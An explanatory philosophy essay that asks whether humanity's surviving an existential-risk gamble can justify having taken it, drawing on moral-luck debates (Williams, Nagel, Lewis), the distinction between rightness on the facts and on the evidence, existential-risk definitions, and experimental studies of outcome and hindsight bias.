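# Whether surviving a gamble with humanity's future can justify having taken it

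## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A gamble with humanity's future is a decision, made for the sake of a gain, that carries some chance of ending the human species or permanently ruining its prospects. One candidate is the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, which some people had worried might set the atmosphere alight. Another is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Humanity survived both. Does its survival do anything to justify the people who took the risk? The answer draws on ethics, decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain), and the study of existential risk, a younger field concerned with dangers of this size.

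A simple case illustrates the difficulty. One person has a revolver with six chambers and one bullet. The gun is connected to a weapon that will kill everyone on Earth if the bullet fires. If the chamber is empty, everyone will share a prize, such as a cure for cancer. The person spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger without consulting anyone. The chamber is empty, so nobody dies and the world gets the cure.

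"It worked, so it was right" is a natural thing to think at this point. Written out, the argument is:

1. The person fired, and everyone lived and got the cure.
2. If the person had not fired, everyone would have lived without the cure.
3. An act is right if it turns out better than anything else the agent could have done.
4. So it was right to fire.

The argument is valid as long as firing and refusing were the only options. If there was also a slower, safe route to the same cure, the argument fails by its own standard, because firing did not beat that route. Lines 1 and 2 only describe the case, so the argument depends mainly on line 3 and on what "right" means there.

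### Five judgements behind one word

Somebody who says the shot was right might mean that it was the best option given all the facts, including the position of the bullet. Success supports this judgement more directly than any other, but the judgement compares options, and survival shows only how the chosen one turned out.

Or the claim might be that firing was reasonable on the evidence. The shooter's evidence was that the cylinder had been spun and held one bullet in six chambers, and nothing that happened after the shot was taken could change that. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) opens with a less extreme example of the same kind. A driver late at night considers speeding through a junction without stopping, to get home and send an email that may save a lot of people a lot of money. By stipulation, no other car is coming, so speeding is perfectly safe, but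 the driver has no way of knowing this.

Whether the shooter was permitted to expose everyone else to the risk is a separate question. Risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, and good odds do not settle whether it is allowed. If everyone on Earth had agreed to the shot beforehand, the evidence about the bullet would be the same, but the complaint "you had no business doing that to us" would lose most of its force.

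Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes an adult who takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. The act is selfish, but it saves the baby's life. Conversely, a shooter tricked into thinking the revolver was a toy might deserve no blame, even if the gun had fired. The problem of moral luck is how far blame may vary with things the agent did not control.

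Last, people may be glad of the result. This gladness is easy to mistake for approval of the decision, and Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why it should not count as approval. A fourteen-year-old is considering having a child now. She knows that waiting would be much better, but also that if she goes ahead, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Her later gladness will be entirely reasonable, but she still ought to wait. On Harman's account, the later preference rests on love for a particular person who does not exist when she makes the choice, so she does not yet have that reason for it. Harman also points out that the girl would be equally glad of a different child born in her twenties, so reasoning from future gladness would support both choices.

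After the shot, too, patients whom the cure saved and the children they went on to have can be glad of it without being mistaken, but their gladness does not retroactively give the shooter a reason. Harman allows that expected gladness is often a good guide, when it indicates that a choice would be best in the ways the agent ought to care about. Gladness is therefore at most a sign that an act was best on the facts, and it has no bearing on what the evidence supported.

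### Right on the facts and right on the evidence

In *On What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes judging an act by the facts from judging it by the evidence. As The Philosophers' Magazine quotes him, an act is wrong in the fact-relative sense just when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense just when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Rightness divides in the same way. Parfit also describes a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the agent actually believed, however unreasonable. Philosophers dispute whether these are several senses of one word or one sense applied to different bodies of information, but either way, whether an act was wrong given the facts is a separate question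 from whether it was wrong given the evidence or the agent's beliefs.

Frank Jackson's 1991 case of the doctor and three drugs is the standard test of which sense should guide a choice. Jill, the doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson gives no figures, so suppose for illustration that "very likely" means 95 percent, that B and C are equally likely to be the cure, and that relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100, no effect 0 and death −10,000. Suppose also that, in fact, B is the cure and A would bring relief.

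| Drug | What Jill's evidence supports | Expected value | Value in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% relief, 5% no effect | 76 | 80 |
| B | 50% cure, 50% death | −4,950 | 100 |
| C | 50% cure, 50% death | −4,950 | −10,000 |

B is the right drug on the facts, but A is right by an enormous margin on the evidence, and almost everyone agrees that Jill ought to prescribe A. She ought to do so even though she knows that A is *not* the best drug on the facts, since whichever of B and C is the cure would do better. Choosing the drug most likely to be right on the facts would not help her. A has no chance of being right in that sense, and B and C each have an even chance, so she would have to gamble the patient's life on one of them. Like the shooter, a doctor who prescribes B and cures the patient has taken a gamble that turned out well.

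The revolver example cannot quite make the point without the drug example. In a plain choice between taking a risk and declining it, someone who holds that only the facts count can say "I don't know what I ought to do" and decline, without choosing something they believe to be wrong. Michael Zimmerman concedes this in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, but thinks Jackson's third drug rules out this reply, because the conscientious doctor picks an option she *knows* falls short of the best. The same structure can arise with the world at stake, if one of two unmarked switches delivers the whole cure at once, the other kills everyone, and a slow research programme will very probably deliver most of the cure at no risk. Anyone who throws a switch and survives has done what was best on the facts, but it is hard to find anything to admire in the decision.

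Mason reports that Fred Feldman, faced with a case of the same structure, still insists that the right act is the one that would in fact be best, and she grants that the example alone does not refute him. Andrić and Tanyi (2016) explain that objective consequentialism, the general form of this view, implies that risk makes no difference to whether an act is right. On that view, line 3 of the argument holds, and the shooter acted rightly whether the risk was one in six or five in six.

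Mason notes that we sometimes want such a verdict. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug cures, she can sensibly say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B, because she means to do better next time. Her patient can just as sensibly say that she was right to prescribe A. But learning that this chamber was empty doesn't help the shooter do better next time, because the next spin moves the bullet.

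A standard based on evidence has to specify whose evidence counts and how well the agent must reason. In his earlier book *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman varies the drug case so that one drug would in fact be best but Jill believes another is. He defends the option that is most reasonable for her to choose from the moral point of view. Mason uses what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances, partly because an actual agent's beliefs could be crazy. Under this standard, a shooter cannot justify pulling the trigger by talking himself into thinking the chamber is empty.

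Mason also leaves open how a reasonable agent should weigh the possibilities. Expected value is the usual method, but when a risk falls disproportionately on one person or group, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad may be more appropriate.

*Ex ante* justification depends on what the decider knew or could have known when choosing, while retrospective justification depends on how the choice turned out. "It worked, so it was right" is a claim of retrospective justification, though people usually say it in a tone that suggests *ex ante* justification.

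### Existential catastrophe and the loss of trial and error

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future prospects. This definition is adapted from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth−originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious example. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists others that would be similarly bad, including a nuclear war after which technological civilisation never re-emerges and an oppressive world government that nobody can remove.

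The definition of an existential catastrophe can also depend on either the facts or the evidence. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, and asks how we should describe the takeover if the overthrow happens. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, the takeover was not one. If it is an event that destroys most of the *expected* value, the takeover was one, and was followed by good fortune on the same scale. Greaves leans towards the expected-value definition, which preserves the idea that avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice on the evidence of the time, even though it turned out far less badly than anyone could have expected.

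In another of Greaves's cases, technology has made the dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes it will end. These people have lived through an existential catastrophe without knowing it. This matters for anyone who argues from survival, because our survival rules out only extinction, not other existential catastrophes.

The definition has critics. *Democratising Risk* argues that the field's founding approach rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing) and strong longtermism, which gives overriding moral weight to the far future. Greaves also acknowledges disagreement about how bad early extinction would be. The revolver case does not depend on resolving this disagreement, because the bullet would kill more than eight billion people who are alive now. The disagreement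 does affect any argument that adds the value of future generations to the stakes.

These gambles differ from ordinary dangerous ones because nobody can recover from losing. Suppose the revolver only fined the player a small sum. After sixty pulls and about ten fines, the player would have a fair idea of the odds and could stop or change the gun. Learning this way requires errors that leave somebody able to notice them and act differently. With the real revolver, the first error kills the player. The chance of surviving even four pulls, with a fresh spin each time, is about 48 percent.

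Bostrom concludes that the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, is unworkable for existential risks. He adds that human instincts and institutions developed through long experience with car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents, all of which left survivors to draw lessons, so there is little reason to expect them to be well calibrated for existential risks. Toby Ord also calls for foresight in *The Precipice* (2020), since such risks "allow no second chances". He puts the chance that humanity fails to get through the coming century at about one in six, which Chivers, reviewing the book, compared to Russian roulette. A society that never tries anything new also keeps the hazards it already has, so people have to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of standing still before they act.

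Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk, even though we now know it could not have ignited the atmosphere. He reasons that for there to be a risk, given what people knew, it is enough that they had to assign the disaster some probability. The revolver's chamber was likewise empty before the shooter pulled the trigger, so in one sense there was never any danger, but the shooter was in no position to rely on that.

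### The order of the steps

Someone judging such a decision does best to ask first whether success can justify a choice that nothing known at the time justified. If the answer is a plain yes, little is left to investigate. Otherwise, they next need to establish what the decider knew or could have known, while guarding against outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision more highly because it ended well. They can then ask whether, given that information, the odds were acceptable for the possible gain.

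The judge should only then ask what survival shows about how large the risk really was. Survival may be evidence of that, but the decider did not have it, and considering it sooner would credit the decider with knowledge that came later. Next, the judge should ask whether this person had any standing to choose for everyone, and how many others were in a position to take the same gamble. Last, the judge should ask whom the gamble exposed, and whether they were the people who stood to gain.

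## Can success justify a choice that was not justified when made?

Bernard Williams gives the best-known argument that it can in *Moral Luck*, an essay first published in 1976. He imagines a man called Gauguin, loosely based on the real one, who leaves his family to live in Tahiti and paint. This Gauguin cares about his family and knows that his leaving may be grim for them. Neither he nor anyone else can tell whether he has the talent to be a great painter. Williams holds that in such a situation only success will justify the choice. Gauguin will have a basis for thinking he was justified in leaving if he turns out to be a great painter, but not if he turns out to have no gift.

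This is a strong form of retrospective justification, because Williams doubts that any rule could have justified the choice beforehand. A rule permitting great artists to leave their families is no use to a man who does not yet know whether he is one. A rule permitting anyone *convinced* of being a great artist to leave would reward vanity. Williams also questions a rule requiring that the conviction be reasonable. He asks what that would involve in practice, and whether Gauguin should consult professors of art. Saying that the world is better because Gauguin left does not help either, since that assesses an event and leaves open whether he decided well.

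Not every failure would show that Gauguin was wrong to go. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he still doesn't know whether he had the talent. Williams calls this luck extrinsic to the project. It leaves Gauguin without a justification, but only his failure *as a painter* can make him positively unjustified. Whether he has the talent is luck intrinsic to the project. Intrinsic luck can also depend partly on things outside the agent. In Williams's other example, Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the relationship breaks down under the demands placed on it. If Vronsky had died in an accident instead, his death would have ended her hopes without showing that they were mistaken.

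Williams uses regret to explain how a later event can bear on an earlier decision. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who sees it will be sorry, but the driver will feel something that a passenger does not, and we would have doubts about him if he too easily came to see it as the passenger does. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret, which people can have only about their own actions, including the unintended results. It often brings a wish to make amends. If the driver would feel at ease on hearing that an insurance company had paid the family, his regret is ordinary. Williams thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to feel agent-regret, and infers that our sense of who we are depends partly on things we did not control.

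We do not judge most decisions by their results. Someone who decides carefully and is unlucky can regret the outcome but still stand by their reasoning, and plan to decide the same way next time. Gauguin's decision is different because it is not one of a series he hopes to get better at, and because it shapes the person who will look back on it. If he succeeds, painting will have given his life much of its meaning, and he cannot at bottom regret the step that made this life possible. He will regret that step most of all if he fails, because the painting he gave everything up for will have proved worthless. Williams concludes that success can, in this sense, justify the decision *for him*.

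Williams does not claim that success justifies Gauguin to his family. Even if he succeeds, he has no right to have them accept what he has to say. Williams compares him to a politician who gets a good result by cheating or injuring some people. The rest of us may accept the politician's justification while the victims properly refuse it, and it would be patronising to tell them that they are too close to see the whole picture.

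Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, asks what the justification is then worth and considers six interpretations, objecting to all of them. The simplest is that the paintings are valuable enough to make up for the harm. But if their value justified the choice, it would not matter whether an injury or a lack of talent kept them from existing. Anna's happiness, moreover, would have left the world nothing comparable. Lang points out that Williams rejects this interpretation too. Someone who defends the revolver shot by pointing to the cure for cancer therefore needs a different argument from Williams's.

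### Verdicts that depend on the result

In his reply to Williams, also titled *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel agrees that luck affects morality but thinks the painter is a poor example. If success cannot justify Gauguin to others and only settles how he feels, then his feelings need not be moral ones. If the verdict were moral, anyone could reach it, and could say before he sailed that leaving would be justified by success if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not.

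Nagel thinks many ordinary verdicts have this conditional form. A parent who has left the bath running with the baby in it knows, while rushing upstairs, that this was an awful thing to do if the baby has drowned and merely careless if not, even though the negligence is the same either way.

Nagel's larger examples are political. The Decembrists, who persuaded the troops under their command to revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had established a constitutional regime. Because they failed, he holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. If the American Revolution had ended in bloody defeat and worse repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for their part in their compatriots' suffering. Neville Chamberlain's agreement with Hitler at Munich would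 still have betrayed the Czechs if Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, but it would not have been the moral disaster that people remember. Nagel accepts that we can also judge each decision by what people could know at the time, but he thinks such a judgement is incomplete because the result determines what the person has *done*.

This is a serious case for letting outcomes count. It fits the way people judge revolutions, and nobody's standards have to change afterwards, since those who start a revolution know beforehand that the outcome will affect how they are judged. But it also seems irrational to Nagel to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and he believes that in a sense this conflict has no solution. He also thinks some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He does not say how risky that is, but if any act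 is that risky, one with a one-in-six chance of killing everyone is a good candidate.

Conditional verdicts are little help to someone who has yet to choose. The shooter can say beforehand, "If the chamber is empty I'll be justified, and if it isn't I'll have killed everybody." Both parts may be true, but the shooter does not know which will apply, and can use them to choose only by asking how likely each outcome is. That means asking whether the evidence supports taking the shot, which success was supposed to make unnecessary.

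### Whether the outcome changes the fault

Many critics deny Williams's premise that Gauguin must wait to learn whether he decided well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, whether he decided well depends on what he had reason to believe when he left about what would become of his family, what signs of talent he had shown, and whether Tahiti was likely to help. If he had never painted and simply felt that he had greatness in him, his reliance on luck would count against the decision even if he went on to paint masterpieces. People do point to results when they justify their past actions, sometimes because they have nothing else to cite. But justifying an action afterwards is an activity, and doing it well or badly doesn't change whether the action was justified.

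The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a similar argument by David Enoch. A basketball coach must pick a player to take the final shot of a tied game, and we can judge whether she picked sensibly without knowing whether the ball went in. Enoch adds that how well she picked is a better guide to her future decisions than the result is.

Williams thought that a view like this leaves no room for agent-regret. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the lorry driver can almost never be sure he did everything possible. He might have driven a little more slowly or had his brakes checked more recently, so it is rational for him to feel a special regret. That explanation may not cover a driver whom an inquiry has completely cleared. But even his regret shows only that he has a special connection with the death, and he can have that connection even if he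 drove perfectly well.

Other replies accept that results affect how we judge people but deny that they affect fault. For example, observers rarely know how committed a would-be murderer was, and success is some evidence of a serious intention. If we could read the minds of two would-be murderers and found them alike, we would no longer have this reason to judge them differently. This kind of argument hardly applies to the revolver, because careful and careless people find the chamber empty equally often.

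Results can also change what a person is responsible for. Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Someone who attempts murder and fails is not responsible for a death, but may be as much to blame as a murderer. On this view, the surviving shooter is not responsible for eight billion deaths, but is responsible for exposing eight billion people to the risk of death, and is as much to blame as if the gun had fired.

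An argument by Matt Talbert (2024) supports the same separation. He compares two cases in which two assassins shoot a victim. In one, either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other, it took both. Whether each assassin contributed more to the death in one case than in the other depends on which theory of causation is correct, but it seems absurd to need such a theory to judge how blameworthy they are. Talbert concludes that how much someone contributed to an outcome does not affect their degree of blame. The outcome could affect the degree of blame only through that contribution, so it does not affect it either.

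On the other side, Michael Moore argues from how we react to harm. We resent people who harm us more than people who nearly did, and we feel guiltier when our carelessness hurts someone. Moore thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Rosell, in *Decisió, justificació i retrospectivitat*, also opposes the idea that what happens after a choice is irrelevant to moral assessment. Zimmerman's distinction can account for much of this resentment and guilt, since a person who has caused a death has more to feel guilty about. The distinction is harder to reconcile with criminal law, which in many places punishes a completed murder far more severely than a failed one.

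In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, David Lewis examines the practice of punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and is put to death for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short sentence for attempted murder. Lewis looks for a justification and finds none that works. The two men were equally wicked and dangerous. The law also can't deter successes separately from attempts, because nobody who attempts a murder makes a further choice about whether to succeed. Success is some evidence that an attempt was wholehearted, but a criminal's age might be better evidence, and nobody would think it just to give older criminals longer sentences on that basis.

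Lewis then offers a justification of his own, which he only half believes. Suppose that courts sentenced every attempted murderer to the same risk he had imposed on his victim. A man who had given his victim an 80 percent chance of dying would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and would die if he drew a short one. Lewis alters this scheme step by step, claiming that no step makes a significant difference to its justice:

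1. The criminal draws a straw on the steps of the gallows.
2. An official draws it secretly before the trial.
3. The official announces the result at once.
4. Criminals with long straws serve a short prison sentence, so that people take the trial seriously.
5. A re-enactment of the crime, with a stand-in for the victim, replaces the straws.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim dies, the criminal dies, and if the victim lives, the criminal serves the short sentence.

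The last scheme is our existing practice. On this interpretation, Dum has won a lottery but is no less guilty than Dee, just as nobody would think a criminal more wicked for drawing a short straw. Lewis suspects that the practice is unjust but admits he cannot explain why. Whether or not it is unjust, a society can punish completed harms more heavily without believing that harm adds to guilt, so the practice is weak evidence for Moore's conclusion.

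If it was wrong to expose everyone to the revolver, a court using Lewis's straws would have the surviving shooter draw from one short straw and five long ones. The court could order this draw without considering how the shot turned out. Under the sixth scheme, the shot itself is the draw. A shooter who loses dies along with everyone else on Earth. A shooter who wins should still serve the short sentence, but people celebrating a cure for cancer may not think to impose it.

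### Being unable to regret a choice

Williams argues that success can justify Gauguin's choice because a successful Gauguin cannot regret having left. In *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his book on regret, Wallace (2016) agrees that Gauguin cannot regret leaving but denies that this justifies anything. Wallace defines all-in regret as a preference, taking everything into account, that something had gone differently, and affirmation as the opposite preference. People who love someone, or who live for a project, affirm the person or the project, and this commits them to affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. On his account, this explains why a young mother like the one in Harman's example cannot wish, all things considered, that she had waited, even though her decision was wrong.

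In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace agrees with a critic that the mature Gauguin can feel pain at what he did to his family, and can wish that he had been able to become the same painter without leaving them. Wallace rules out only an overall preference for having stayed. Another defence of Williams is that Gauguin's project already gave him good enough reasons on the day he left, and his later lack of regret merely reflects them. Wallace replies that this makes it hard to see why Gauguin had to wait for success.

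Dan-Cohen (2008), in *Luck and Identity*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Painting became so much a part of Gauguin that a life without it would no longer have been his, so to regret becoming a painter would amount to wishing to be someone else. Nobody can coherently wish that, but being unable to regret a choice is not the same as approving of it. Dan-Cohen also objects that Williams's test reverses the usual order, since we normally have to know whether there was something bad about a choice before we can tell whether regret is appropriate.

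Wallace applies the affirmation dynamic even to events far outside anyone's own decisions. Some of the people we love may exist only because a war or a famine brought their ancestors together. If so, we are committed to affirming that war or famine, even though it plainly does not deserve it. Wallace regards such commitments as absurd, and concedes that someone could coherently love a person while taking no view of what had to happen first, but he doubts that many people love in this way. Whether or not he is right about that, the example shows that we cannot in general infer "it was justified" from "we cannot regret it", because that inference would justify the war or famine.

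The revolver shot would give a whole population the young mother's reason for not wishing it undone, since within several generations there might be hardly anyone who would have existed without the cure. They would have that reason even if the risk had been five in six or the shooter had fired out of boredom, so their inability to regret the shot does not show whether the gamble was defensible.

### When failure leaves nobody to judge

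Gauguin's project is his own, and other people survive if it fails. His family can tell him what they think of his decision, and he can look back on it himself. Williams describes how the decision looks after success and after failure, and in his example someone is there to see it after either outcome.

When a gamble puts everyone's survival at stake, only survivors can judge it, so hearing that it worked does not help to separate good gambles from bad ones. Suppose somebody fires the revolver once in each of 600 worlds. With one bullet in the six chambers, about 500 worlds survive, and with five bullets, about 100 do. In both cases, all the survivors can say that it worked. When less is at stake, people are left to report the failures. If 600 hopeful painters left for Tahiti, many would presumably come home with nothing to show for it, and their families could describe the cost. The historical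 record likewise includes the Decembrists and Chamberlain as well as the founders of the United States.

The lack of anyone to judge after extinction is a bigger problem for Williams's account than for Nagel's. Williams holds that an intrinsic failure makes a decision unjustified because of how the agent must see that decision when looking back from a life the failure has emptied. After extinction nobody looks back, so a gamble with everyone's lives could turn out justified but never unjustified. Nagel holds that verdicts which depend on outcomes are objective and timeless, so his verdict on failure would be true even with nobody left to deliver it. Somebody would have to state it before the gamble, though, because nobody could afterwards. Some existential catastrophes leave survivors who could judge the gamble. For example, people living under a world government that nobody can remove could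 condemn whoever had risked bringing it about, if they knew what had happened.

Williams's reason for waiting until the result is in also applies poorly here. It depended on Gauguin having nothing sensible to consult, whereas the shooter can work out the odds by counting the chambers. People who take real risks with humanity's future rarely have anything so exact, but they often have calculations to check and specialists to ask, and they can still reason from a poor estimate.

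A defender of Williams might answer that the project can belong to humanity as a whole. If a civilisation builds its life on the cure, its members will look back on the shot much as the successful Gauguin looks back on leaving his family, but with no abandoned family to complain. This answer has some force if the people at risk had already adopted the project. In the revolver case, however, the shooter chose the project and committed everyone else to it before they had adopted it, and any attachment they later feel to it is a result of the shot.

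In his essay, Williams mentions in passing a closer parallel than Gauguin. A trustee may not gamble with money that belongs to children, even if they would get all the winnings and even if he would be entitled to take the same gamble with his own money. Here, Williams writes, "success itself will not remove, or start to remove, that objection". The shooter holds other people's lives much as the trustee holds the children's money, and sharing the prize with them makes no difference. The claim that only success could justify the choice, and that success would be enough, therefore does not carry over from Gauguin's case to a gamble with humanity's future.

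Other parts of his view do survive. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic luck is useful for asking whether things went well for the reason the deciders were counting on. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment is safe, and it is safe for the reason they gave. Their project has succeeded in something like Williams's sense. If the calculation was wrong and an unrelated power cut stopped the experiment in time, they had good extrinsic luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, on Williams's view, if Gauguin succeeded by extrinsic luck, for example because an eccentric critic found a way to make his mediocre paintings meaningful to viewers, he would presumably be neither justified nor unjustified.

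Williams also describes someone who reasons badly, succeeds by luck, and is glad to have acted but still feels self-reproach or alarm about it. It would be fitting for the shooter to feel the same way.

Williams's concession about complaints applies here too. Gauguin's family can complain about what they lost. The survivors of the revolver shot lost nothing and gained a cure, but they can still object that a stranger risked their lives without asking them. If Williams is right about people wronged for the sake of a good result, the survivors should decide whether the cure answers that objection.

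## Judging the decision without being swayed by the outcome

Someone who accepts that success cannot justify a bad decision may still rate the decision more highly because it succeeded. Much of the research on this outcome bias builds on *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which reports five experiments with American undergraduates.

In the first, 20 students read 15 short medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. Elsewhere in the list, the students read the same case, except that the man died. They were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind each decision, and they rated it from 3 (clearly correct, and the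 opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was successful. They rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design may understate the effect of the outcome.

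A reader of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out, so the third experiment used money. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel settles the gamble, and the students judging him know everything he knows. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four such gambles, winning raised the average rating by 9.91 points. Ratings also depended on how a gamble he turned down would have ended. Taking the certain $200 averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

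Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher. In the fourth experiment, a few students defended using outcomes, and one wrote that a good result shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". This treats luck as a skill, as does trusting the revolver's owner with a second shot because the first went well.

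### A larger test

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, and registered their predictions and analyses beforehand. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient; psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

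The corresponding effects in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the figures hard to compare. Aiyer and colleagues also had participants confirm whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision. The researchers acknowledge that this may have drawn participants' attention to the result.

Most of the 692 participants did not share the view of the seven students in 1988. When asked on a five-point scale whether they should take the outcome into account, their average answers were above 4, and only 44 people chose one of the two lowest points. Many of the others may have been judging whether the operation was right given the actual facts, which would make their ratings consistent with their own standards. The 44 who rejected the use of outcomes are a better test of bias. They still rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 versus 0.96, an effect size of 0.64.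 Because the group was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08, so the bias could be slight or very large.

Aiyer and colleagues found that people held the decider more responsible after a success (6.01 out of 7 on average) than after a failure (5.51), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. If the same holds for larger gambles, people will tend to credit a lucky decider with both the good result and good judgement.

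When the physician made the decision and the patient died, 29 of 175 participants raised ethical concerns in their written explanations, mostly that the choice belonged to the patient. When the patient lived, 16 of 177 did. The physician had the same right to decide in both versions. The researchers did not test this difference, but it suggests that a good result makes people less likely to ask who was entitled to choose.

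Neither experiment included people who heard no outcome, so neither can separate the effect of a good outcome from that of a bad one. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included a no-outcome condition in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They gave 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners four cases, chosen to range from excellent to poor care, and randomly varied whether each case came with a good outcome, a bad one or none. The outcome made no significant difference in the excellent case, which concerned a headache. The table gives the percentage of physicians who rated the care adequate in the other three.

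| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88 | 84 | 44 |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 43 | 31 | 9 |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24 | 8 | 5 |

When the care was good, almost all of the distortion came from learning that the outcome was bad. When the care was poor, learning that the outcome was good tripled the approval rate from 8 to 24 percent, though the confidence intervals overlap. People who review a gamble that humanity survived always know that it ended well, so the chest pain case is the closest match for a reckless gamble that paid off.

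Knowing the outcome also changed the physicians' estimates of the odds, an error known as hindsight bias. In the chest pain case, they put the chance of a bad outcome at 38 percent when told the patient did well, 49 percent when told no result and 62 percent when told the patient did badly. Someone who carefully compares the risk and benefit of a past gamble can therefore still misjudge it, because knowing that it went well lowers their estimate of the risk.

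### When the outcome is evidence

As Baron and Hershey acknowledge, it is often rational to judge decisions by their results. A decision-maker usually knows things that a later judge does not, and the result can be a clue to what those things were. For example, if we know only that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision.

Suppose a hospital administrator thinks a surgeon is equally likely to be careful, operating only when the risk of death is 8 percent, or reckless, operating when it is 40 percent. If the next patient dies, the probability that the surgeon is reckless rises to 83 percent. If the patient lives, it falls only to 39 percent, because most of a reckless surgeon's patients live too. So we may learn little about a decision-maker from a single success, even when outcomes are legitimate evidence. If the administrator reads in the file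 that the risk was 8 percent, the outcome provides no further evidence of the risk the surgeon accepted.

Baron and Hershey put the judge in this last position by giving the students the same probabilities as the decider, so the outcome could not reveal anything the decider had known. Some students may not have believed what they read, but the fifth experiment makes this explanation less plausible. The 111 participants, all taking a course on decision making, imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was known to be half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the mystery deck.

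In one version, the other student drew a winning red card from the mystery deck, put it back, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. Switching was a poor choice because the red card was a reason to think that the mystery deck held more red cards. In another version, both draws lost, and switching after the first loss was sensible. Participants who used the result properly would have trusted the student more after the losses. Instead, after the two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

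Historical records are seldom complete, and decision-makers may misrepresent what they knew. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are more useful for judging decisions in these conditions. Outcomes become less useful as more documents become available, so anyone judging a decision should look for those documents before considering the outcome.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that would have been a catastrophe if not for something outside the decision-makers' control. Psychologists also use the term for smaller failures. A near miss poses a difficulty that a plain success does not, because people can still record it as a success even though it revealed the danger.

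Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed.

In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the main explanation was not that these participants had revised the odds, as a good statistician might. The participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely.

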